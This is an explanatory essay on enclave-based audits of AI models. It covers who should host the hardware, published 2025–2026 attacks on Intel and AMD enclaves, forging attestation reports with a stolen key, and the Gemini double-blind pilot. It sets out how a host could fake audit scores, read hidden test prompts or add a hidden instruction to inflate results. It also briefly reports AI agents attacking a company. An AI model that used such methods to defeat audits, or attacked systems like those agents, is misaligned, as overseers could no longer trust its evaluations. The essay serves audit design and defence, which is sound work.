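# Who should host the hardware in an enclave-based audit of an AI model

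## Who does what in an enclave-based audit

An enclave-based audit lets an outsider test a company's AI model while both sides keep their secrets. The developer owns the model, and the auditor, which may be a regulator, a government institute or a private evaluator, brings the tests. Each sends its material, encrypted, into an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine. The tests run inside the enclave, and only the result comes out. Trials so far are few and small. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) mentions one from 2024, in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and the developer Anthropic ran five rows of test data against GPT-2, an old and tiny model. Trask, Messing and colleagues also report their own pilot on a commercial Gemini model from Google.

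The host is the party that keeps the computer in its building, so it can open the case, attach instruments to the computer or unplug it. The host could be the developer, a regulator, or someone with no stake in the result, and the choice depends largely on what each could gain by cheating.

### Why both sides want secrecy

Outside evaluators mostly reach a commercial model through the developer's API, the interface customers use to send questions and receive answers. Even this access is at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of AI companies. The developer's servers receive every test question in readable form. The developer can promise not to log the questions, and a contract can forbid their reuse, but Trask and colleagues argue that such arrangements can fail by accident and let the questions end up in the training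 data of a later model, which then scores better than it should. They cite earlier work that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models.

Alternatively, the developer could hand over a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers almost never agree to this, because anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

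Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) define this problem formally in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Let P be what a party wants to keep private and R what it requires from the other party, with subscripts M for the model owner and E for the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if the evaluator needs something the model owner wants to hide (P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> is not empty), or if the model owner needs something the evaluator wants to hide (P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> is not empty). If both are true, the problem is mutual. An ordinary API creates the second overlap, because the developer's servers have to read a question to answer it.

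The developer's secrets include the model's weights, architecture, training data and the details of its safeguards. The evaluator's secrets are its test questions and scoring methods. It hides them to keep them out of the model's training data, and because a test of, say, cyberattack skills may itself contain dangerous material. Bucknall and colleagues also describe how secrecy makes it more tempting for a developer to swap versions of a model, since one may do well commercially and another in an audit. The evaluator therefore needs proof of which version it tested.

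Not every audit has the mutual problem. If the tests are public, only the weights need hiding, and Bucknall and colleagues say that their lists do not apply in full to every evaluation. Where the problem does arise, researchers now tend to propose secure infrastructure, though *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in place.

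### How an enclave keeps a secret and proves what it runs

On a normal rented server, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones) can read and change the memory of everything that runs on it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), an enclave company's primer on the chip maker AMD's version of the technology, explains how the hardware removes this ability. A small separate processor on the chip generates an encryption key for each virtual machine. The memory controller uses the key to encrypt data going to the memory chips and decrypt data coming back. The hypervisor still assigns memory and processor time, but it can read only encrypted data, and the hardware raises a fault if the hypervisor swaps pages of memory or replays old ones.

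AI models need a large enclave, so a confidential virtual machine, which holds a whole operating system, suits them best. The Gemini pilot paired one with a graphics processor that has its own protected mode. A small model can run on the main processor alone, but slowly. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) notes that an observer can still see the pattern in which the enclave reads and writes memory, even if the contents are unreadable, and that frontier models are too big for a single enclave. Trask and colleagues leave spreading one audit over many machines to future work.

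Attestation lets a distant party check what software an enclave is running, which encryption alone does not. As the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the software changes. The chip signs a report containing this fingerprint with its attestation key, a secret key that the chip maker certifies. Anyone who receives the report can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one they expected. They can also require the report to include a random number they have just chosen, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

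A fingerprint identifies software but doesn't show how it behaves. Asad and colleagues point out that the chip will sign for a program with a back door just as it will for a clean one. Somebody therefore has to read the source code and rebuild it to confirm that it gives the same fingerprint. When the code is proprietary, the checker can't do this. Imamura (2026) notes in *Attestable Audit* that the checker then learns only that something with that fingerprint is running.

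In key release, a party encrypts its secret, sends it to the machine, and withholds the decryption key until the machine's attestation passes its checks. *RFC 9334*, the internet engineers' reference document on attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives protecting a machine-learning model as a standard use. The manufacturer's server hands over the model, or the key to it, only after checking the device. This protection fails if someone can forge the attestation report, because they can then obtain the key.

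### One audit from start to finish

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a working version at the University of Cambridge, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test code and test data. The audit then goes as follows.

1. The enclave starts from a published software image that anyone can inspect and rebuild. It generates a pair of keys, one public and one secret, and publishes an attestation that contains the public key. This shows that the key belongs to an enclave running that image.
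2. The developer checks the chip's signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed image. If both are right, it encrypts the model with a fresh key, locks that key with the enclave's public key, and sends both.
3. The auditor makes the same checks and sends its test code and data in the same way.
4. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the tests in a sandbox, a compartment that keeps the model's code and the auditor's code from tampering with the rest. The output is one aggregated result.
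5. The enclave publishes the result with a second attestation, which binds it to the hashes of the model and the tests, in a public log. Then it shuts down.

The model's hash also guards against the developer swapping versions. When the developer later uses another enclave to offer the model to users, the software there compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Users can check that enclave's attestation before typing anything.

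The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's cloud enclave service, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while an ordinary graphics processor produced 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000. Most of that gap is due to the enclave's lack of a graphics processor. Trask and colleagues, who used a protected graphics processor, cite an overhead of under 5% and say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

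Schnabl and colleagues describe the infrastructure as untrusted and belonging to a third party. They count people with physical access and people with administrator rights as attackers, and argue that isolation and memory encryption keep the data from both. They exclude denial-of-service attacks. They also say that everyone has to trust the hardware vendor. In the prototype, that vendor is AWS, which also owns the data center, so the infrastructure they describe as untrusted belongs to the one company that all parties must trust. Imamura observes in a footnote that Nitro Enclaves, unlike enclaves in the strict sense, rely on the hypervisor.

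Moving the protocol to AMD's chips, which Schnabl and colleagues think is possible, would not settle who should host the hardware. Asad and colleagues write that AMD's design relies on the physical host not to carry out invasive attacks on the hardware. It therefore offers less protection against someone with physical access to the machine than is promised in the Cambridge threat model.

### Six roles, often in fewer hands

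Talk of "running the enclave" can refer to several quite different jobs.

| Role | Job in the audit | Power that comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Supplies the weights and the code that runs the model | Can refuse to take part, or submit a different version |
| Auditor | Supplies the tests and often the scoring code | Chooses the questions |
| Host | Has physical control of the machine | Can open it, move it or unplug it |
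| Launching party | Starts and pays for the enclave | Can shut it down |
| Chip maker | Builds the processor and certifies its attestation keys | Can undermine every report if it mishandles those keys |
| Verifier | Checks attestation reports | Can pass a bad report or reject a good one |

Birkholz and colleagues allow one organisation to fill any number of such roles, and in practice one often fills several. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned the model and the cloud and also ran the service that signs and verifies the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires the other side to trust Google more. The roles can be partly separated. Google Cloud offers an enclave product for parties that distrust each other, and according to its *Confidential Space overview*, customers on Intel chips can have Intel's service check the attestation instead. In Trask and colleagues' general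 scheme, each participant verifies for itself, so nobody has to rely on another's verdict.

People most often confuse the launching party with the host. If a government institute rents a confidential virtual machine from Google and starts an audit on it, the institute is the launching party. Trask and colleagues say this gives it one special privilege, switching the enclave off, but Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* says a hostile customer in this position can also rewrite the disk, intercept network connections or restrict the enclave's memory to try to trigger a badly tested error. Google designed the software image to withstand these attacks, and says the customer can neither read the data nor change the code. Google still controls the hypervisor, the firmware and the building, and the overview does not cover attacks on Google's own cloud.

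If the institute instead buys a server with the same processor and puts it in its own basement, the audit software can be identical, but the institute is now the host rather than a customer. It controls the hypervisor, which the enclave is built to resist. It can also open the case and tap the connection between processor and memory, which the chip's design mostly does not protect against. Birkholz and colleagues conclude that a checker may reasonably trust a device on its own premises and distrust the same device on someone else's. Asad and colleagues note that when the machine is rented, the customer trusts the cloud provider to keep the hardware secure but treats the provider's hypervisor as hostile.

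### What a host could want

A host can do three kinds of harm. It can falsify the result by producing a signed result that did not come from running the agreed tests on the agreed model. It can extract secrets by getting the weights or the tests out of the enclave in readable form. It can also deny access, which keeps the audit from starting, finishing or being repeated. Enclaves offer no protection against denial of access. AMD's design does not guarantee availability because, as Asad and colleagues remark, no design can enforce it against whoever controls the power switch.

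Falsification and extraction are closely related because a stolen attestation key enables both. A host that gets the key out of the chip by a physical attack can sign a report for an enclave that does not exist. It can then attach an invented score to the report, or show the report to the other party and receive the keys to that party's material. But a defense against one harm may not help with the other. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' enclaves so that readers can rely on whichever attestation they trust, but concede that a single broken enclave would then be enough to leak the weights or the tests.

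Developers can cheat in some ways without access to the hardware, no matter who hosts it. For example, Imamura notes that a developer could run many audits and show only the flattering ones, so whoever relies on the results should prescribe the tests in advance.

The incentives to steal or cheat that depend on who hosts the hardware are different for the developer and the auditor. A developer that hosts the audit already has the weights, but it could want to steal the tests or forge a good score. If the auditor hosts, it already has the tests, but it could want the weights, and so could someone who breaks into its facility. The auditor has less reason to forge a score, because it can make an audit harsher or gentler by choosing other questions.

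The losses differ as well. An auditor can usually write new questions after a leak, unless the old ones were dangerous in themselves, but a developer cannot undo a leak of its weights. A forged score mainly hurts people outside the audit, such as the regulators and customers who rely on it. Imamura concludes from both sides' motives that the machine's host should have no reason to attack either of them, and names cloud companies as natural candidates, provided they are neutral. Google might not be, because it sells cloud services and also develops Gemini.

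## What the owner of the machine can do to an enclave

The host's motives matter because Intel and AMD, which make the processors, don't claim that their enclaves can withstand someone who can open the server's case. In 2025, academic researchers broke into both companies' enclaves with home-made equipment, the cheapest costing less than €50 and the rest less than $1,000. They needed physical access to a running server, which a host already has.

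### What the chip makers promise

Intel sells two kinds of enclave for servers. SGX protects a single program, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine. AMD's counterpart to TDX is SEV-SNP. All three encrypt the computer's memory, which stops some physical attacks. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper on tying enclaves to known data centers, notes that the encryption defeats someone who takes the memory away and analyses it elsewhere. The protection excludes attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module to watch or redirect the traffic while the machine runs.

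Intel and AMD both restated this exclusion on 28 October 2025, in reply to an attack named TEE.fail. In a security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD counts a technician who can touch a switched-off machine as an adversary, but not the host of a running one. They describe the exclusion as part of the architecture and don't expect a later version to remove it. AMD has narrowed it a little, with firmware that checks at startup for one kind of tampering with the memory modules and records the check in the attestation report.

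NVIDIA, whose graphics processors (GPUs) run most large models, publishes only overviews of its protected mode. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the design together from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100, a GPU from the first generation with this mode. By their account, NVIDIA assumes an attacker who may have physical access, can intercept traffic between the main processor and the GPU, and can unplug the GPU and move it. NVIDIA excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks such as cutting open the chip package to probe the memory inside. The GPU's protected mode works only together with an enclave on the main processor, so whatever Intel or AMD excludes is also a gap in NVIDIA's protection, even though NVIDIA's promise sounds broader than theirs.

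These exclusions make sense for the customers the companies had in mind. A business that rents a virtual machine worries about the provider's administrators, a hacked hypervisor and the other tenants on the server. Providers used to address these worries with background checks and access audits. Enclaves address them in hardware and leave the locks, guards and cameras to the data center. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, observes that cloud companies often market the technology as equivalent to a computer on the customer's own premises, and so as resistant to physical attack, although the chip makers explicitly exclude such attacks.

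Stronger memory protection also reduces speed and capacity. Intel used to sell a version of SGX for personal computers that resisted interposers better, because its encryption also depended on a value that changed with every write. It could protect 512 MB of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) describes the weaker server design as the trade-off for raising this limit to 1 TB. The old limit is too small for an AI audit. Even the small Llama model in the Cambridge prototype has 8 billion parameters, which would fill 1 GB at one bit each. Intel has since discontinued the older version, partly because of its performance, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), a Japanese enclave company's proposal for certifying who manages a machine.

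### Why encrypted memory still leaks

Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory deterministically. The ciphertext, or encrypted data, depends only on the original data, the key and the memory address. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the wires both times.

Somebody watching the wires can see when a value repeats, even though they can't decrypt it. If a program keeps writing either "yes" or "no" to one address, the watcher sees only two ciphertexts there. If they ever learn which value the program was writing at one moment, they can read every later entry. Intel's announcement describes the result as a dictionary that translates ciphertext back into plain text. This attack works on data with few possible values, and would be useless against a long random number written in one piece. But encryption software often processes a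 secret key in small pieces, each with few possible values.

Determinism also makes tampering easier. An old ciphertext still decrypts correctly at its address until the key changes, so someone who can put it back can return that part of memory to an earlier state. The researchers who found two of the 2025 weaknesses told The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, that one attack mainly broke confidentiality and another mainly broke integrity, both because the encryption was deterministic.

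Newer AMD processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory. Asad and colleagues therefore treat this leak as closed on current hardware. That is correct for software attacks, but the ciphertext still travels to the memory chips, and a host with an interposer can observe it on the way.

### Three attacks from 2025

Battering RAM came first, at the end of September, from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham. Its interposer redirects the processor's memory accesses, which let the researchers into protected memory on both Intel and AMD servers. The same team had earlier attacked AMD's enclaves with BadRAM, using equipment that cost $10, according to SecurityWeek. AMD responded to BadRAM with a check at startup, which Battering RAM bypasses. KU Leuven says that limited access to the motherboard is enough, and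 gives maintenance staff and government surveillance as examples of who might have it.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail, two attacks that read memory traffic without altering it. WireTap extracted an attestation key from Intel's SGX with second-hand electronics, as SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported. It needed the older DDR4 memory, so a careful auditor could still have insisted on newer servers. TEE.fail removed that option a few weeks later by doing much the same on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

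| Attack | Hardware affected | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 servers with Intel SGX or AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, including the power to alter it |
| WireTap | DDR4 servers with Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 servers with Intel SGX, Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | An Intel key that makes forged SGX and TDX reports possible; signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

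Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues say that a hobbyist could now manage it. Their Intel key came from a machine with an "UpToDate" attestation status, which an auditor's verifier would look for. The AMD machine had ciphertext hiding. The researchers also controlled the operating system of the server they attacked, which a burglar would struggle to do but a host already does.

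No software update will fix this. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors through microcode, the low-level code it can update after sale. Fixing it would require a new processor with a redesigned encryption engine. Sakurai, writing in September 2026, considers it unrealistic to wait for one.

### Attacks in 2026 that need no interposer

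The following year, researchers published attacks that a host can carry out without touching the memory. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the secret from which AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, EPYC Milan, derive their attestation keys. They assumed an attacker who controls the server's operating system and can change its firmware.

AMD derives a different attestation key from the secret for each firmware version, so that a machine with old, faulty firmware can't sign a report as if it had the repaired version. Whoever has the secret can produce the key for any version, including versions AMD has yet to release, so updating a Milan chip can't restore confidence in it. AMD acknowledged the first half of the attack and published a security brief on it in May 2026. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan processors, and an audit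 can avoid it by refusing them.

Shen and Qin also list several attacks in which a hostile hypervisor defeats SEV-SNP's protections. One of them, Fabricked, published in 2026, manipulates how the chip routes data internally during startup. AMD fixes flaws of this kind by issuing an update and raising a version number. The attestation report includes that number, so a verifier can reject any machine that lacks the fix, but it cannot detect an interposer this way.

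### Reading one machine's secrets

A host that succeeds with a physical attack can do one of two things, and the damage spreads much further with one than with the other. In the more limited case, the host reads or alters the memory of the machine running the audit. The interposer must be in place during the audit, and the host obtains whatever that one enclave holds.

In the Cambridge protocol, a host that learns the enclave's one short secret key can decrypt the weights and the tests from the encrypted copies that passed through its network, so it doesn't need to copy the whole model out of the enclave piece by piece. The listening attacks are also best at extracting encryption keys.

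An attack that can alter memory also threatens the score. If the host changes a number in memory after the enclave starts, the software's fingerprint is still correct, and the chip signs a genuine report for a false result. Nobody has demonstrated this on an AI audit, but the kind of access that Battering RAM gives would allow it.

When many machines share a secret, compromising one can compromise the others. Chuang and colleagues tried their attack on Secret, a blockchain network whose members all keep the same master key inside SGX enclaves. Breaking one member's enclave gave them the master key for the entire network. An audit that spread a frontier model over dozens of servers with one common decryption key would have the same weakness.

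### Forging reports with a stolen attestation key

The owner can also steal the key that signs attestation reports. The 2025 attacks did this on Intel's processors, which, as Sakurai explains, hold the key in main memory when they use it. AMD's chips keep theirs in a separate security processor. TEE.fail therefore exposed secrets inside an AMD virtual machine but not the attestation key, although the Milan attack later extracted one from older AMD chips.

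Suppose a developer has 10,000 servers with Intel processors and extracts the key from just one. When an auditor asks it to host an enclave-based audit, the developer generates a key pair on an ordinary computer instead of starting an enclave. It then uses the extracted key to sign a report stating that the agreed audit software is running and that the new public key belongs to that software.

The auditor's verifier finds a valid signature from a processor that Intel certifies as genuine, and the software fingerprint matches the agreed one. If the auditor asked for a fresh random number in the report, the report includes it, because the developer can sign new reports at any time. The verifier approves the report, the auditor sends its tests encrypted to a key that the developer holds, and the developer decrypts and reads them.

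The developer then makes up a score and signs a second report that binds it to the hashes of the real model and the real tests. Anyone who later compares the deployed model with the public log will find that the hashes match. If the auditor were the host, it could use the same forgery to obtain the developer's weights. Letting every participant check the attestation, as Trask and colleagues propose, would not help, because they would all be checking the same forged document.

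If a verifier accepts any genuine chip, one compromised chip in 10,000 is enough for an attack, and the 9,999 honest ones give no protection. If each of N chips has an independent chance p of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, which is about 63% for 10,000 chips with a chance of one in 10,000 each. This figure understates the risk from a dishonest host, which can buy one processor of an accepted type and compromise it deliberately. The processor never has to enter the data center where the audit supposedly happens because, as *Proof of Cloud* points out, current attestation reports don't reveal where a machine is.

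The theft of the key can also happen months before the audit, in which case an inspector who opened the server named in the contract during the audit would find nothing attached to it. Intel can revoke the certificate for a leaked key, but only after somebody discovers the leak. Sakurai notes that revocation may take time even after the leak is reported to the manufacturer.

A verifier can reduce this risk by accepting only chips on a list. Intel's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from, so the verifier can reject a key stolen from a server that isn't on the list. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists for machines in physically secure places. But the list still includes the machine that will run the audit, and that machine's host can attack it like any other. Sakurai's version explicitly does not cover attackers who can reach the listed organization's own hardware.

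### Why the GPU doesn't rescue the audit

In an audit of a large model, the weights are in the GPU most of the time. The GPU has its own attestation key and report, and it would be convenient if that report could make up for a broken one from the main processor.

A machine's owner who can forge the report for the confidential virtual machine on the main processor can also get around the GPU's attestation, according to Chuang and colleagues. They presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU workloads with no enclave protection while passing the checks. The GPU's report covers only the GPU. The virtual machine normally fetches and checks that report and confirms that the two chips are working together, so if its own report is forged, there is no trustworthy evidence of the connection. Gu and colleagues add that the virtual machine holds all the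 sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU, and has full authority to configure it, so breaking into the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection as well.

NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs protect the links between chips better. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that pairs them with Intel's TDX and encrypts traffic both between the GPUs and to the main processor. A remote verifier checks attestation reports from both chips, and the GPU releases the session keys only after attestation passes. This makes larger models practical and leaves less unencrypted traffic to tap. However, the system still relies on TDX reports, which the TEE.fail attack can forge.

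Published accounts conflict on whether the GPU encrypts its own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, does and the H100 does not, but at the time no cloud company offered the B100 in its protected mode for testing. *CloakLM* (2026) says that both generations leave the weights unencrypted in memory and only control which software may read it. It explains that the GPU reads the weights for every step of its work, and that decrypting them each time would slow it too much. Until NVIDIA publishes a clear specification, an auditor or developer should probably assume that *CloakLM* is right.

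The GPU's memory is unencrypted but hard to reach, because it sits inside the same package as the processor, under protective layers and among very dense wiring. Gu and colleagues expect that trying to probe it would carry a high chance of destroying the chip. The attacks on NVIDIA GPUs that they list use other methods, such as measuring electromagnetic emissions or exploiting shared caches, and most assume the attacker can already use the GPU directly. A host that wanted the weights could get them more cheaply through the main processor's memory, using an interposer that costs less than the server it plugs into.

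### When the host is the suspect

Defenders of the technology answer that physical attacks are rare because an attacker has to get into a guarded building, find the right server, open it unnoticed and leave no traces. Sakurai argues that an attack is impossible if the attacker can't reach the machine. Asad and colleagues even regard the 2025 results as support for AMD's threat model, since the results show that whoever runs the data center has to protect against physical attack.

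An ordinary cloud customer can reasonably rely on the cloud company's physical security, because the likely physical attacker is a dishonest employee, whom the company has every reason to catch. In an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Gloria Z accepts that cameras and locked cages deter such employees in normal cases.

Physical security is a much weaker defense when the company hosting the server has something to gain. The company does not have to break in, it employs the guards, and it can tamper with the server before the other party knows the server exists. KU Leuven says the Battering RAM attack leaves no trace, and if opening the case did interrupt a log or show up on camera, the host would hold the log and the footage. Against physical attacks, the party that runs a chip must also secure it, so enclaves do not provide the separation between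 those roles that security expert Bruce Schneier describes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

Blockchain projects faced this problem before AI auditors did, because many of them let strangers join with a server at home if it passed attestation. One such project, BuilderNet, handles millions of dollars a month and uses Intel's TDX so that users need not trust server operators. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. They report that enclave projects responded by checking whether the hardware is in a secure cloud facility, which implies that it matters who the host is.

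Gloria Z considers a harder case, an international treaty under which inspectors monitor AI data centers that belong to the states they are inspecting. The suspected state has physical access to the chips, perhaps long before the inspectors arrive, and she calls extracting keys through an interposer "relatively low-hanging fruit". A company hosting its own audit has far less money and legal immunity than a state, but the attack costs under $1,000, so the difference in money doesn't matter. A company might hold back because one of the engineers involved could talk, and regulators could then treat the forged audit as fraud. Those risks are real deterrents, but they would be just as strong without an enclave.

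Even so, she calls the security problems of enclaves numerous but fixable. AMD and others keep repairing software flaws, which supports her view. Fixing deterministic memory encryption would require a manufacturer to design a new processor and accept that it will be slower or protect less memory. She says such designs need effort and commercial will. Anyone planning an audit before they exist has to choose a host with present chips in mind.

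ANSSI reached a more severe judgment without relying on the strongest of the three attacks, TEE.fail, which appeared four weeks after its paper of 1 October 2025. It concludes that enclaves are not secure enough even against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and that anyone with physical access may be able to extract keys and so void every guarantee of attestation. No current enclave platform has been through a Common Criteria evaluation, the standard international security certification, according to ANSSI, and customers can't yet verify all the software that starts in a rented confidential virtual machine. ANSSI still advises people to switch the protection on, because it makes many attacks harder at little cost, but advises against relying on it when the provider may be hostile.

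In that situation, ANSSI tells users to find a provider they trust or to run their own hardware behind their own physical security. This is sound advice for a bank or a ministry protecting its own data, but in an audit two parties have secrets to protect. If either one hosts the machine, the other faces the hostile host that ANSSI warns about.

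## The case for the developer's data center

An audit in the developer's own data center doesn't require a second copy of the weights. The developer already guards the building, so nobody has to equip and defend another one for a test that may last a few days. A company worried about its weights may need no other reason to host the audit itself. Trask and colleagues say one advantage of their double-blind method is that developers don't have to transfer weights to an evaluator's infrastructure.

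Moving a model also requires moving or replacing the hardware and software it runs on. Trask and colleagues write that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 GB, so storing them requires 13 graphics processors with 80 GB each, which leaves little memory for computation. A regulator would have to buy such a cluster, learn to run it, and install serving software that the developer regards as a trade secret. If engineers adapted the model to different chips for the audit, they would also have to show that it still behaves like the one customers use.

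An auditor who wants to test unfinished versions of a model every few weeks would also struggle if the developer had to ship each one to another site. Outside evaluators have often tested only the finished version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because some of the worst problems may arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Its example is the break-in of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

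These arguments apply fully only to a developer that owns its data centers, as Google does. A developer that rents its computers has already accepted an outside host, because a cloud company physically controls the machines that hold the weights.

### The Gemini pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the best example of a developer-hosted audit, a pilot on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that Google announced on 27 August 2026. Google DeepMind supplied the model, Google Cloud supplied the machine, and OpenMined supplied PySyft, software that coordinates what each side uploads and approves.

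OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two evaluations. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, ran one with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the other, using its own prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation.

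AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of the AILuminate benchmark, which no model had processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers wrote them under non-disclosure agreements, and most members of the MLCommons working groups never saw them. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them.

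The pilot ran on one Google Cloud A3 server, with an Intel processor that used TDX and one NVIDIA H100 with 80 GB of memory. Flash Lite fit on that single GPU, so the pilot did not need to spread the model over many machines. Google sent the weights into the enclave uncompressed.

Trask and colleagues set out the procedure as follows.

1. The developer gathers its weights and serving code, and the auditor gathers its prompts and scoring code.
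2. One of them starts and pays for the enclave, which loads a locked-down operating system and PySyft.
3. Each side requests an attestation and checks it.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock version of its model or benchmark for the other to practice on.
5. Both upload their real material and code, blacking out any lines they consider secret.
6. Each side reads the other's code and approves it. For the blacked-out lines, PySyft's companion software confirms that they use only functions on an agreed list.
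7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever side the two have chosen.

The agreed list is new compared with the Cambridge protocol and its sandbox. It works because even the most secret AI program consists largely of elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, which anyone can look up in open software libraries. If the hidden lines can call only operations that can't send data anywhere, the auditor can know without reading those lines that they can't leak the prompts.

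OpenMined says that neither auditor could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. Trask and colleagues publish no scores or running times. Their figure of less than 5% computing overhead comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post about the H100, so it is the chip maker's estimate for the hardware and is little evidence of how fast Gemini ran in the enclave.

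### What the auditors had to take on trust

In the pilot, the agreed list did not cover all the code. Gemini's serving software uses some of Google's own functions, which are not in any open library, and the team judged that replacing them would take too much engineering for this project. As a result, nobody outside Google could inspect all the code. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

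This gap matters because that code ran in the same enclave as AVERI's prompts. Trask and colleagues themselves warn that code the user can't check might copy the user's data and send it out. Google would not have to touch the hardware to do this. In the pilot, the model server communicated with the other software through a channel that works only within one machine, which makes an accidental leak less likely but doesn't rule out a deliberate one.

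The auditors also had to trust that the operating system inside the enclave was built from the source code Google publishes. Google also publishes the fingerprints of the official versions, and an outside party has validated the build process. But each build takes private signing keys as an input, so an outsider who compiles the same code can't get the identical file. The auditors relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report as well. Trask and colleagues disclose all these limits and say that future work will address them.

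An outside test of the same family of machines had similar results. The security firm CENSUS ran protected AI workloads on A3 servers with TDX and the H100. Its paper *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* reports that the basic isolation and attestation worked as intended. However, customers received a fingerprint of the virtual machine's firmware without its source code, and they also had to trust online services run by the vendors.

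### Does cheating take two companies?

Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would need the chip maker's help to break an enclave's guarantees, so a user who thinks such collusion unlikely can have very high confidence in the result. The TEE.fail attack contradicts the claim that this help is needed, since the researchers obtained, without Intel's help, the means to forge reports for TDX, the technology in the pilot's server.

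The paper also claims that a provider could physically inspect the memory or the hard disk without recovering readable data, because the encryption keys are in hardware that no software can read. That is true of a memory module removed from the machine, but not of a running server with an interposer. The paper supports this claim with an AMD document from 2020 and a Google Cloud blog post from 2023, and cites none of the 2025 attacks. It concedes that the whole scheme breaks if a chip's secrets leak, but treats that as a remote possibility.

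Nothing suggests that Google attacked its own server, but the assumption about collusion is least convincing when, as here, the cloud provider is also the company under audit and has an interest in the score. If Google later ran such audits on its TPUs, the processors it designs for AI, it would also be the chip maker and wouldn't need another company's help to carry out an attack.

A dishonest host might want the prompts most of all. AILuminate's reserve prompts are valuable because no model has seen them, and Google could train its next model on them. If someone noticed, they would struggle to prove that Google did it deliberately, because test questions also leak into training data by accident.

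Developers have a motive to raise their scores. Trask and colleagues cite research on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, where one leading developer tested 27 private versions of its models and published the best one. A host whose serving code nobody else can read could raise the score more subtly, for example by adding a hidden instruction to every prompt that tells the model to be especially careful. The score would then accurately measure a system that no customer uses. Forging the whole report would give the developer any score it liked, but this is the most dangerous choice because nobody can explain a forged signature as a mistake.

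How much this matters depends on what the audit is for. Isaac and colleagues emphasize benchmark contamination, and an enclave in Google's cloud reduces the risk that prompts are logged and then used for training. If a regulator used the score to decide whether Google may release a model, Google would have much more to gain from an attack, and the same setup would offer AVERI or a government institute little protection.

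### Hardened hardware with an outside review

One possible reply is that a developer can build hardware that even its own staff can't get into, and then invite outsiders to review it. Google has done something like this for another purpose. Its Private AI Compute, introduced in November 2025, runs Gemini on sensitive data from people's phones and is supposed to keep that data from everyone else, including Google. An auditor's prompts would need similar protection.

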